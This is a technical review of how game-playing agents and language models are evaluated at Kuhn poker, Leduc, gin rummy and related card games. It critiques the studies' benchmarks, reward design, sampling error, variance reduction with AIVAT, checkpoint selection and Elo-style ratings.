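In Leduc, a player who can always fold never has to lose more than the one-chip ante on average. A loss of 3 chips a hand means either that the adversary removed the option to fold where the agent needed it, or that the agent didn't learn to fold where it still could. Kujur doesn't report the changed game's equilibrium value, the control needed to tell these explanations apart. An experimenter could freeze the learned removals, run CFR on the resulting game and compute its value for the first player. The difference between this value and the value of ordinary Leduc is the unavoidable loss. A best response to the agent, computed under the same removals, would show how much of the remaining loss comes from poor play.

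If the value of the reduced game were around −2.7, the agents trained from scratch would have learned about as well as possible. Kujur notes that CFR doesn't protect against the removals unless someone runs it again on the changed game. The same is true of any method that produces a policy for one set of rules.

### Algorithms discovered on small games

A learning algorithm can work under new rules even when the policies it has already produced can't be reused. Li and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite the code of CFR, and scored each version by its exploitability after 1,000 iterations on four small games: three-player Kuhn, two-player Leduc, and small versions of Goofspiel and liar's dice. They then tested the best version, VAD-CFR, on 14 other games, including some from families not used in the search, such as versions of Battleship. Across all 18 games, VAD-CFR had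 the lowest exploitability of the methods compared in 15 and never ranked lower than third.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the algorithm one at a time to see which mattered outside the four training games used in the search. They summarised each effect by averaging the middle half of the games on a logarithmic scale. Removing the part that tracks how much the regrets fluctuate made exploitability about seven times higher on the training games but only 7 percent higher on the test games, so this part had mostly adapted to those four games. Removing the part that leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average policy raised exploitability on the test games about a hundredfold.

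A simplified version of VAD-CFR kept only three parts. Its exploitability was about six times higher than VAD-CFR's on the training games but 24 percent lower on the test games. So an algorithm can overfit to a set of games, as a policy can overfit to a set of opponents. However, the test games were not entirely held out for the simplified version, because Li and colleagues had seen how each part affected results on them.

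Training and test used the same number of iterations. Leaving out the first 500 iterations makes sense in a run of 1,000, but would be impossible in a run of 400 and might do little in a run of 100,000. Testing the algorithm with other numbers of iterations would show whether it had also adapted to the length of the run.

### Fine-tuning language models on card games

A language model can read the rules of a new game in its prompt, so the same model can play Kuhn, Leduc and gin rummy without any change to its input format. *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on eight card games. The training examples were the winner's moves from many games played by a teacher program. The teacher was a DQN agent for Leduc and a rule-based player for gin rummy. Each played against random opponents and supplied 400,000 examples.

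The table shows average scores for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, and for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The opponents in these three games play at random.

| Model | Leduc | Limit Texas hold'em | Gin rummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.405 |
| Qwen before fine-tuning | 0.63 | 1.05 | −0.530 |
| Qwen trained on Leduc | 1.24 | 2.56 | −0.584 |
| Qwen trained on limit hold'em | 1.18 | 2.84 | −0.520 |
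| Qwen trained on gin rummy | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.196 |
| Qwen trained on all eight games | 1.24 | 2.66 | 0.177 |

Training on Leduc more than doubled the score in limit hold'em, and training on limit hold'em nearly doubled the score in Leduc, but neither helped with gin rummy. The researchers conclude that training transfers more between games with similar rules.

These opponents make the conclusion hard to judge. A random player often folds good hands, so betting aggressively wins chips in every form of poker. A model could learn that from Leduc and apply it to hold'em without learning anything about hidden cards. In one result from the study that points this way, a Llama model trained on Leduc scored 6.98 in no-limit hold'em, while the same model trained on no-limit hold'em itself scored 4.92.

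All three models scored 1.244 in Leduc after training on it. Timbers and colleagues found that a best response wins 2.37 chips a hand from a random player, or about 1.19 points on the scale used here, where two chips count as one point. Allowing for small differences in the rules, the fine-tuned models had probably reached the maximum. This shows that they can copy a teacher who beats random players, but not that they would do well against other opponents.

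In gin rummy, RLCard's default reward is 0.2 for a knock and 1 for gin, so a player who never goes gin can average at most 0.2. The models trained on gin rummy alone scored between 0.196 and 0.208, as expected from imitating a teacher who knocks early. GPT-4o scored 0.405 without any training on the task, which would require going gin in at least a quarter of its games. By these rewards it played better than the trained models, though its score comes from only 100 games.

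Fine-tuning on the games also made the models considerably worse at general knowledge, mathematics and programming. A second round of training on 60,000 examples from those subjects and 8,000 from the games restored some of this ability. The Leduc scores stayed at 1.24, and most of the other game scores changed little.

### The same game in eight languages

The wording of a prompt can change how a model plays even when the rules stay the same. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had small language models play against copies of themselves in six games, including Kuhn poker. Each copy received its instructions in one of eight languages. Native speakers checked the translations, and card names and commands such as "bet" stayed the same in every language.

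The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the eight languages. The last column is the gap between a model's best and worst language in Kuhn, measured as the share of games won minus the share lost.

| Model | Bets the jack | Bets the queen | Invalid actions | Gap in results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.8–2.4% | 41.6–63.3% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.05 |
| Qwen 3 | 22.5–47.4% | 58.3–82.9% | 0.8–7.0% | 0.13 |
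| Ministral 3 | 36.8–52.6% | 46.4–66.6% | 8.8–20.9% | 0.20 |

Gemma bet the queen 41.6 percent of the time in Malay and 63.3 percent in Hebrew, yet its results hardly depended on the language, probably because this mistake loses few chips. Against an equilibrium opponent, opening with a bet on the queen earns 1/6 of a chip less than checking. Player 1 holds the queen in a third of hands, so the difference between Malay and Hebrew is worth about 0.012 chips a hand, if the rates apply to that seat. Kuhn was among the least sensitive of the six games by this measure, but the measure would miss even a large change in exploitability because each model played only against itself. A copy of Gemma is unlikely to exploit the fact that Gemma almost never bluffs.

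For a model such as Ministral, the results also depend on the ability to give a valid answer, not just on strategy. A player that made an invalid move got one chance to correct it and lost the game if it failed. Ministral's rate of invalid actions was 20.9 percent in Hebrew and 9.3 percent in English, so some of its losses in Hebrew may have been due to invalid moves rather than poor strategy. All three models have only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and Cheng and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently.

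### A language model that adapts to new opponents

*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to adjust to its opponent. The model plays three games in a row against the same player, writing a short reflection after each and reading its reflections before the next game. Its training reward depends on how much it improves from one game to the next. In Kuhn poker, it trained against conservative, aggressive and intermediate opponents, then played a CFR player it had never faced.

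Against the training opponents, the trained model's success rate in the third game was 65.6 percent. The same model without training scored 64.8 percent when prompted to reason before acting. All the success rates in this comparison are multiples of 1/128, so each method probably played 128 games, which would make the gap between these two a single game.

The success rate against the CFR player was 50.8 percent. Yang and colleagues call this the theoretical ceiling and take it as evidence of generalisation. But an equilibrium player has no weakness to exploit, so a tie with one can't show that the model adapted.

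The ceiling is also doubtful if success means winning the hand, as the paper's description of the rewards suggests. A player who bets and calls with every card when acting first wins 61 percent of hands (11 in 18) against an equilibrium opponent, because the opponent folds every jack and most queens. That player still loses 1/9 of a chip a hand, because the pots it wins are smaller than the ones it loses. Yang and colleagues told the model to maximise its chips but gave it +10 for a win and −10 for a loss, whatever the size of the pot. Folding then earns the same −10 as calling and losing, so a model trained on this reward has no reason to fold. The reward in effect changes the game's payoffs, which gives the game a different equilibrium.

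### How well current models play

The most informative results on recent models come from games that nobody had played before. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that generates two-player betting games from a family that includes Kuhn and Leduc. The program varies the deck, hand sizes and betting order, and adds features such as auctions, card swaps and chances to peek at the opponent's cards. In one game, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight. A hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king, so a player who relied on memories of poker would overvalue the kings.

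Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 varied games and had twelve language models play more than 40,000 matches. Each match is one deal, which the two models play again with the seats swapped. The table gives some of the scores. The difference between two models' scores estimates how many chips ahead the better one will finish, which is twice what it wins because the other loses the same amount.

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
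|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The researchers also solved 27 games exactly. In these, the frontier models earned the equilibrium value against an equilibrium player, while weaker models lost to it. Older models did much worse. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), an improved form of CFR beat every language model tested in Leduc and limit hold'em, including GPT-4o and o4-mini. But the frontier models could still be exploitable, like the earlier Kuhn and Leduc players that broke even with an equilibrium player.

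The ranking also predicted how well the models did in newly generated games and in six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. This held even after Shadarevian and colleagues took account of the models' general ability, which is evidence that some strategic skill carries over between sets of rules. It doesn't show that the models can learn about an opponent, because they had no memory of earlier deals.

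For gin rummy, the best-known figures come from GameLab, a testing platform owned by the games company Arkadium. GameLab's *Leaderboards* at one point listed win rates of 86.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 68.8 for Gemini 3 Pro and 60.0 for GPT-5.2. In June 2026, Arkadium (2026) announced a new ranking, with win rates of 73.8 percent for GPT-5.5, 72.1 for Gemini 3.1 and 44.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 79.9 for an average human. Each model's win rate is against the other models ranked at the time, and all of those had changed too, so Claude's lower figure doesn't show that it got worse at gin rummy.

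The older leaderboard also gives weak evidence that early knocking helps. Gin accounted for 9.6 percent of Claude's wins and 44.2 percent of GPT-5.2's, under rules with the usual 25-point bonuses for gin and for an undercut. Claude, which usually knocked, won more often. This fits the result that Kelidari and colleagues got with simpler scoring, but the two models differ in many other ways that could explain the gap.

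### Illegal moves and different prompts

A conventional agent chooses from a list of legal actions, but a language model writes text that a program must interpret. How an evaluator treats an answer that isn't a legal move can affect the score as much as the model's strategy does. Shadarevian and colleagues' program substituted a random legal action for at most 0.33 percent of any model's moves. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a model forfeited the game if it failed to correct its answer. In GameLab's *Can frontier AI models actually play Gin Rummy?*, a model gets up to three attempts per turn.

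All five models in GameLab's first experiment tried at least once to discard a card they had just taken from the discard pile, although the prompt forbids it. We can infer little from this rule-breaking about which card the model would have discarded otherwise. In the June ranking, DeepSeek 4 won 0.2 percent of its games. Invalid answers or timeouts might explain a rate that low as easily as bad play, and the announcement gives no breakdown. An evaluator can separate such failures from bad play by reporting the share of illegal moves and repeating the test with the model choosing from a numbered list.

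Prompts also differ in how much help they give. GameLab's prompt asks for an action with no explanation and shows only the last three discards. *PokerSkill* (2026) describes a system that identifies the hand's features, narrows the options and supplies written advice for the situation before the model decides. Its score measures the whole system, so it can't be compared with the score of a model given only the rules.

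Sometimes the setup changes the game. *PolicyEvol-Agent* (Yu and Feng, 2025) describes a Leduc player built from a language model that revises its picture of the opponent after every hand. The game program reveals the opponent's card at the end of each hand, apparently even after a fold. This made the agent's learning problem easier than that of the opponent-modelling methods described earlier, which had to allow for the cards that folds hide.

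### Checking for recall

The equilibrium of Kuhn poker was published in 1950, and the solution to Leduc is easy to compute and share. A language model's training data may therefore include the answers. If the model plays Kuhn well, it may be reasoning about the game or repeating a published strategy.

A model that has read about a strategy can't necessarily use it. According to *PokerSkill*, frontier models have learned from poker books, forums and solver analyses, yet play far below expert level when they are given only a plain description of the hand. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* also found models choosing actions that contradicted their own reasoning.

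Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen in several languages on Nim, a game of taking objects from piles that has a well-known winning rule. When Qwen moved first, it found the one winning move 80.8 percent of the time in English, 24.6 percent in French and 4.0 percent in Hebrew. Yet it mentioned the rule slightly more often in French than in English. A model that does poorly in one language may therefore still have learned the strategy, and describing the strategy correctly doesn't show that it can play.

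Shadarevian and colleagues generate new games, so a model cannot have memorised the solutions. An experimenter could test whether a model relies on recall in Kuhn poker itself by changing the names and the payoffs separately.

The first change would replace the jack, queen and king with cards numbered 14, 37 and 52, and remove the words "Kuhn" and "poker" from the prompt. The equilibrium stays the same. If play gets worse, the model was probably relying on the familiar names. The experimenter should also ask the model which of two cards wins, in case it has misunderstood the new ones.

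The second change would keep the familiar names and double the antes. A model that works out its strategy should then call with the queen three times in five, while one that repeats the published solution will still call one time in three. A model that fails only this test recognises the game but doesn't adjust to the stakes. Combining both changes would show whether the familiar names led it to the published answer.

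Kuhn poker has only 12 information sets, so the experimenter can describe each one to the model 200 times and record how often it chooses each action. A program can use these 2,400 answers to estimate the model's whole policy and compute its exploitability in the changed game. The same method is feasible in Leduc, which has 288 information sets if suits are ignored. The method works only if the model has no memory of earlier hands, since its policy would otherwise keep changing.

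If the experimenter can only run matches, a different change of payoffs works better. With antes of one chip and a bet of three, a player who opens by bluffing with the jack loses at least 1.5 chips on average against anyone who calls with the king, while a player who checks and folds loses only 1. A model that follows one of the published strategies that bluff with the jack will therefore lose chips even to an equilibrium player.

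## Sampling error, selection and ranking

Over a limited number of hands, an agent's average winnings differ from its true average because of the cards dealt and the random choices both players made. An evaluator has to know how large this sampling error is likely to be before treating a difference between two agents as real.

### How many hands a match needs

Suppose an agent's winnings have a standard deviation of *s* chips per hand. Over *n* independent hands, the standard error of the average is *s*/√*n*, and about 95 percent of matches give an average within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. To measure the average to within *d* chips, an evaluator therefore needs

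$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

If *s* is 3 chips and *d* is 0.05, *n* is about 13,800 hands. A margin of 0.01 chips would take 25 times as many, or about 346,000.

The standard deviation, *s*, depends on who is playing. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) measured an *s* of 3.51 chips in Leduc when an equilibrium player met a copy of itself, and 5.76 when it met a player that calls or raises at random. For a margin of error of 0.05 chips, the first match needs about 19,000 hands and the second about 51,000. A short trial match between the actual players gives a better estimate of *s* than a guess.

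For a win rate *p*, the standard deviation per game is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so it can be calculated without a trial. The best gin rummy agent trained by Kelidari and colleagues won 34.2 percent of 2,000 games against their expert. The standard error is √(0.342 × 0.658 / 2,000), or 1.06 percentage points, so the margin is ±2.1 points. With 400 games, the margin would be about ±4.7 points.

The difference between two agents' win rates has the sampling error of both. In the same study, adding memory raised the win rate from 19.2 to 24.3 percent, a gain of 5.1 points. The margin of error on that gain is 5.7 points if each figure comes from 400 games, and 4.7 if each comes from 600. The final agent's lead of about four points over the earlier champion is also close to the limit of what the matches could detect. The champion played between 400 and 600 games against the expert, so the margin on the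 lead is between 4.2 and 4.9 points.

### The same cards for both agents

Playing more hands is the simplest way to reduce sampling error, but an evaluator can often get the same precision with fewer hands. Swapping seats removes any advantage of position, and giving both agents the same cards removes much of the luck of the deal.

Against a Kuhn poker player who always bets and calls, an equilibrium policy in the second seat wins an average of 1/9 of a chip per hand. A best response, which calls every bet with the queen, wins 1/3. Measuring this difference of 2/9 to within 0.05 chips takes about 8,000 hands for each policy if the two play separate matches.

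If both policies play the same deals, their results differ only when the player holds the queen and the equilibrium policy folds. The best response then does 3 chips better if the opponent has the jack and 1 chip worse if the opponent has the king. Each of these cases occurs in one deal out of nine. The variance of the difference falls from 5.2 to 1.06, so about 1,630 deals are enough.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) gives the general rule. If the two agents' results have equal spreads and a correlation of ρ, pairing improves precision as much as multiplying the number of runs by 1/(1 − ρ). In the Kuhn example, ρ is about 0.8, so each paired deal is as informative as about five unpaired ones. Pairing doesn't help if the results are uncorrelated, and it makes the comparison less precise if the correlation is negative.

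In a direct match, the two agents can play every deal twice, swapping seats and therefore cards. *Seeding for Success* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2025) estimated the benefit of this mirroring for eleven tabletop games by having search programs play each shuffle 1,000 times. In poker, mirroring reduced the variance per game from 0.249 to 0.113, so the same precision would need fewer than half as many games. In Hearts the variance fell only from 0.222 to 0.196, and in Dots and Boxes it didn't fall at all. Mirroring helps most when the cards largely decide who wins, because each agent then usually wins once and the two results cancel out. The paper describes its estimates as upper bounds on the savings.

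The two hands of a mirrored pair are not independent, so the evaluator should average each pair and compute the standard error from those averages. A match of 2,000 hands then has 1,000 data points.

None of this is necessary in small games if both policies are fixed, because a program can compute the exact expected result of a match. Rudolph and colleagues provide software that does this in under two minutes for their five games.

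### Subtracting luck with AIVAT

Exact calculation is impossible in full-sized poker or gin rummy, but an evaluator can estimate how much luck affected each player's result and subtract that amount. The best-known method is AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool), which Burch and colleagues introduced.

The best response in the Kuhn example wins an average of −1 chip with the jack, 0 with the queen and 2 with the king, or 1/3 overall. The king is therefore worth 5/3 more than the average card, and subtracting this from a hand that won 2 chips gives a corrected score of 1/3. A hand with the jack loses 1 chip, but the jack is worth 4/3 less than average, so the corrected score is also 1/3. Scores for hands with the queen still vary because they depend on the opponent's card, but the variance over all hands falls by more than half. Correcting for the opponent's card as well would remove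 the remaining variance.

The estimates don't have to be right. Suppose the evaluator wrongly values the king at 1 chip. The three estimates then average zero, so the corrections are +1 for the jack, 0 for the queen and −1 for the king. The corrected scores are 0, 0 and 1, which still average 1/3. Because the evaluator knows the true probability of each card, the corrections always average zero, so a bad estimate removes less of the luck but doesn't bias the score.

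AIVAT applies the same correction to the random choices of any player whose policy the evaluator knows. It also replaces that player's actual hand with an average over every hand the player could have held, weighted by how likely the player was to act the same way with each. This is fair because the opponent couldn't see the hand and would have acted the same way whatever it was.

In Leduc, Burch and colleagues took their value estimates from equilibrium play. When both players also followed the equilibrium, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 3.51 chips to less than 0.01. Against the random caller and raiser, where the estimates fitted less well, the standard deviation fell from 5.76 to 1.44, which cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of 16. In no-limit Texas hold'em, it fell by about two thirds, which cuts the number of hands by a factor of ten.

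*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) relies on this tenfold saving to test language models at no-limit Texas hold'em. Each model plays 5,000 hands against a strong poker program. AIVAT uses the program's known policy, so it doesn't need the models' own probabilities. The table shows two results from March 2026, in big blinds per hundred hands.

| Model | Chips actually won | After AIVAT | Standard error after AIVAT |
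|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |

Chip counts over 5,000 hands are weak evidence of which player is better. If results vary as much as Burch and colleagues measured for hold'em with smaller stacks, the margin of error is about 36 big blinds per hundred hands. Here, chip counts alone would have suggested that both models beat the program.

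AIVAT leaves some uncertainty too. The five best models scored between −16.0 and −22.3, and the differences among them are within the margin of error. The benchmark's main table also reports uncertainty inconsistently. The figure after the plus-or-minus sign is one standard error for GPT-5.4 (3.7) but 1.96 standard errors for Claude Opus 4.6 (8.6), so Claude's result looks more than twice as uncertain even though the two standard errors are similar.

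AIVAT is unbiased only if the evaluator fixes the value estimates before looking at the hands. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, demonstrated this by tuning the estimates to minimise the variance on 10,000 recorded hands between the poker program Pluribus and human professionals, then evaluating those same hands. All 14 players appeared to have won about two big blinds a hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By tuning the estimates in other ways, they could produce apparent proof from the same hands that every player had won, or that every player had lost.

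How far the standard error can be reduced also depends on knowing a player's policy. Without Pluribus's action probabilities, an earlier method that corrects only for the cards reduced the standard error from 88 to 85 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The original analysis, which used those probabilities, had a standard error of 25.

### Hands and training seeds

All these methods measure one trained agent more precisely, but they don't show how another agent would perform if trained the same way from a different random seed. Kelidari and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent in Leduc with eight seeds, and its results against a near-equilibrium player ranged from +0.005 to −0.169 chips a hand. Luck in the test hands may account for part of this range, but a researcher who trained only one agent could have reported anything from a tie to twice the average loss.

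If the true strength of agents varies between seeds with a standard deviation of τ, and each of *k* agents plays *n* hands, the standard error of the method's average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{s^2}{kn}}$$

Suppose τ is 0.1 chips, *s* is 3 and the evaluator can play 100,000 hands in total. With one agent, the standard error is 0.10, and playing more hands would not reduce it below that. With ten agents playing 10,000 hands each, the standard error is 0.033.

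With few seeds, 1.96 is also the wrong multiplier. It is meant for a known spread, but a spread estimated from three results may be far too small by chance. The *t* distribution allows for this with a multiplier that depends on the number of seeds minus one, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The multiplier is 4.30 for three seeds, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten.

Skewed results need even more seeds. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers five runs almost always too few for strong claims and warns that even 30 may not be enough. *Position* (2024) finds that bootstrap intervals, which researchers compute by resampling their results, are unreliable for comparing algorithms across a set of tasks when each algorithm has fewer than about 100 seeds per task. Few card-game studies use close to that many.

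An evaluator who trains attackers has to distinguish the seeds used to train the agents from those used to train the attackers. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains ten agents with each method, then trains attackers against each agent using ten seeds. Its main results use the most successful attack on each agent and compute the error over the ten agents. Counting all hundred attacks on a method's agents as independent results would make the method's average look more certain than it is.

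### StratFormer's intervals recalculated

The tests of StratFormer, the Leduc agent that adapts to its opponent, used paired deals but only three trials per opponent. Caen and colleagues calculated each margin of error by multiplying the standard error over the three trials by 1.96. The correct multiplier is 4.30, which makes every margin about 2.2 times as wide. The table shows the results, in big blinds per hand, for the nine opponents whose published interval excludes zero.

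| Opponent | Gain over equilibrium play | Published margin | Corrected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong maniac | +0.821 | 0.074 | 0.162 |
| Strong loose aggressive | +0.193 | 0.030 | 0.066 |
| Mild maniac | +0.173 | 0.031 | 0.068 |
| Strong passive | +0.139 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Strong nit | +0.084 | 0.045 | 0.099 |
| Mild tight passive | +0.071 | 0.026 | 0.057 |
| Strong tight passive | +0.046 | 0.038 | 0.083 |
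| Mild passive | −0.058 | 0.050 | 0.110 |
| Mild over-caller | −0.171 | 0.025 | 0.055 |

Caen and colleagues count six significant gains, but seven gains exceed the margins they report. After the correction, five remain, because the gains against the strong nit and the strong tight passive player are smaller than their corrected margins. The loss to the mild passive player is also no longer reliable, but the loss to the mild over-caller still is.

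Testing against twelve opponents also makes a false positive more likely. If the agent had no real advantage or disadvantage against any of them, and the tests were independent, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one 95 percent interval excluded zero. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 percent error rate by the number of comparisons, only the gains against the strong maniac and the strong passive player remain significant. The other gains may still be real, because with only three trials, a gain can pass such a strict test only if the results barely vary.

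Treating the 9,000 hands against each opponent as independent would give a narrower interval, but it would be hard to justify because the agent's play depends on earlier hands in the session. Running 20 sessions instead of three would be better, but it would still test only one trained network. Training took about 72 hours, so training networks from ten seeds would take about a month on the same machine.

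### Choosing the best checkpoint

Researchers often save many checkpoints during training and report the one that scores highest. Suppose a run produces 20 checkpoints that all have a true win rate of 30 percent, and each plays 400 games. The standard error of each score is 2.3 percentage points, and the highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The reported win rate will therefore average about 34 percent.

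In nine gin rummy runs by Kelidari and colleagues, the best checkpoint scored on average 2.5 points more than the last one. They don't say how many games these scores are based on. If each run had ten equally good checkpoints and each checkpoint played 400 games, luck alone would produce an average gap of 3.5 points. With 600 games, the gap would be 2.9. The observed gap is therefore weak evidence that the agents got worse after their peak. Testing the best and last checkpoints in new games would show whether the decline was real.

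Choosing among training settings creates the same bias. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the bias grows with the number of settings tried and shrinks with the number of seeds used to test each one. A method with many settings to tune can therefore appear better than a simpler method that is just as good. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training scores tend to be optimistic compared with scores from separate validation, so they should not replace a separate test.

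Retesting a chosen checkpoint in new games removes the bias that comes from luck, but a checkpoint chosen for its success against one opponent may also suit that opponent unusually well. It would keep that advantage in any number of new games against the same opponent, including the 2,000 in which Kelidari and colleagues retested their chosen checkpoint.

Evaluators can avoid both problems by using separate opponents for selection and testing. They choose the checkpoint and all settings using the selection opponents, then run a single evaluation against the test opponents, with new deals. If they change the agent after seeing the test result, those opponents have become selection opponents, and the next version needs new test opponents.

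In Leduc, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest exact exploitability doesn't involve luck in the cards. However, if a researcher trains ten agents and reports only the least exploitable one, the figure is correct for that agent but overstates how well the training method typically performs.

### Ratings, cycles and the pool

With many agents to compare, evaluators usually run a tournament and summarise it with ratings. The Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the Elo ratings used in chess, gives each agent one number *r* and predicts that agent *i* beats agent *j* with probability

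$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

A single rating per agent can't represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose one agent always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. If each pair plays the same number of games, each agent wins half its games, so all three get the same rating. Equal ratings predict an even match between any two of them, but in each pairing the same agent wins every game.

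The ratings also depend on who takes part. If a second scissors player joins, rock wins two of its three matches, each scissors player wins one and draws one, and paper wins one. Rock now has the highest rating, although no agent has changed how it plays. Exploitability doesn't have this problem, because a best response to an agent stays the same whoever else is in the tournament.

*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) measured these effects over 1.33 million games of Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands in which a player who draws the exploding card without a Defuse card loses. The agents were checkpoints from ten training runs. Fifty of them played a round robin with 500 games per pair, and the top 20 by rating then played another with 2,000 games per pair. Two agents illustrate the problem: a specialist that wins heavily against some opponents and loses to others, and an all-rounder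 that wins narrowly against nearly everyone.

| | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Games won, 50 agents | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Opponents beaten, 50 agents | 38 of 49 | 47 of 49 |
| Games won, top 20 | 53.9% | 54.5% |
| Opponents beaten, top 20 | 8 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

In the larger tournament, the specialist ranked first by rating but eighth by number of opponents beaten, a measure on which the all-rounder ranked first. When only the top 20 agents remained, the all-rounder also ranked first by rating, although its 0.6-point lead in games won is within the margin of error of about 0.7. The specialist fell to ninth by opponents beaten because it lost to most of the other strong agents.

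Counting opponents beaten also has a weakness, because it treats near-copies as separate opponents. Nine of the top 20 agents came from the same training recipe, so an agent that can beat that recipe's style can gain up to nine wins from one skill. Ananda Kumar mentions Nash averaging as an alternative, which weights opponents by an equilibrium calculated from the tournament results. In the example with two scissors players, those two would share one third of the weight, and all four agents would tie.

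In the larger tournament, 15 percent of the trios among the top 20 agents formed a cycle. On its own, this figure is weak evidence of real cycles, because chance would produce cycles in 25 percent of trios if all 20 agents were equally good. Better evidence comes from the 26 of 190 pairs in which the lower-rated agent won by more than the margin of error. Chance would produce only about five such results among equal agents.

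The order changed again when the agents played opponents from outside the tournament. Among the top 20 agents, three from a recipe that trained more often against fixed opponents ranked 16th, 17th and 20th by number of opponents beaten. Against two language models, these three had the highest win rates of the 20, at 92.5 to 92.8 percent. The all-rounder came fourth with 92.2 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Ananda Kumar recommends reporting a rating together with the number of opponents beaten and the results against outside players.

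The tournaments measure these particular agents precisely, but each training recipe was run with only one random seed. Another million games between the same agents wouldn't show whether training against fixed opponents generally produces agents that do better against outsiders.
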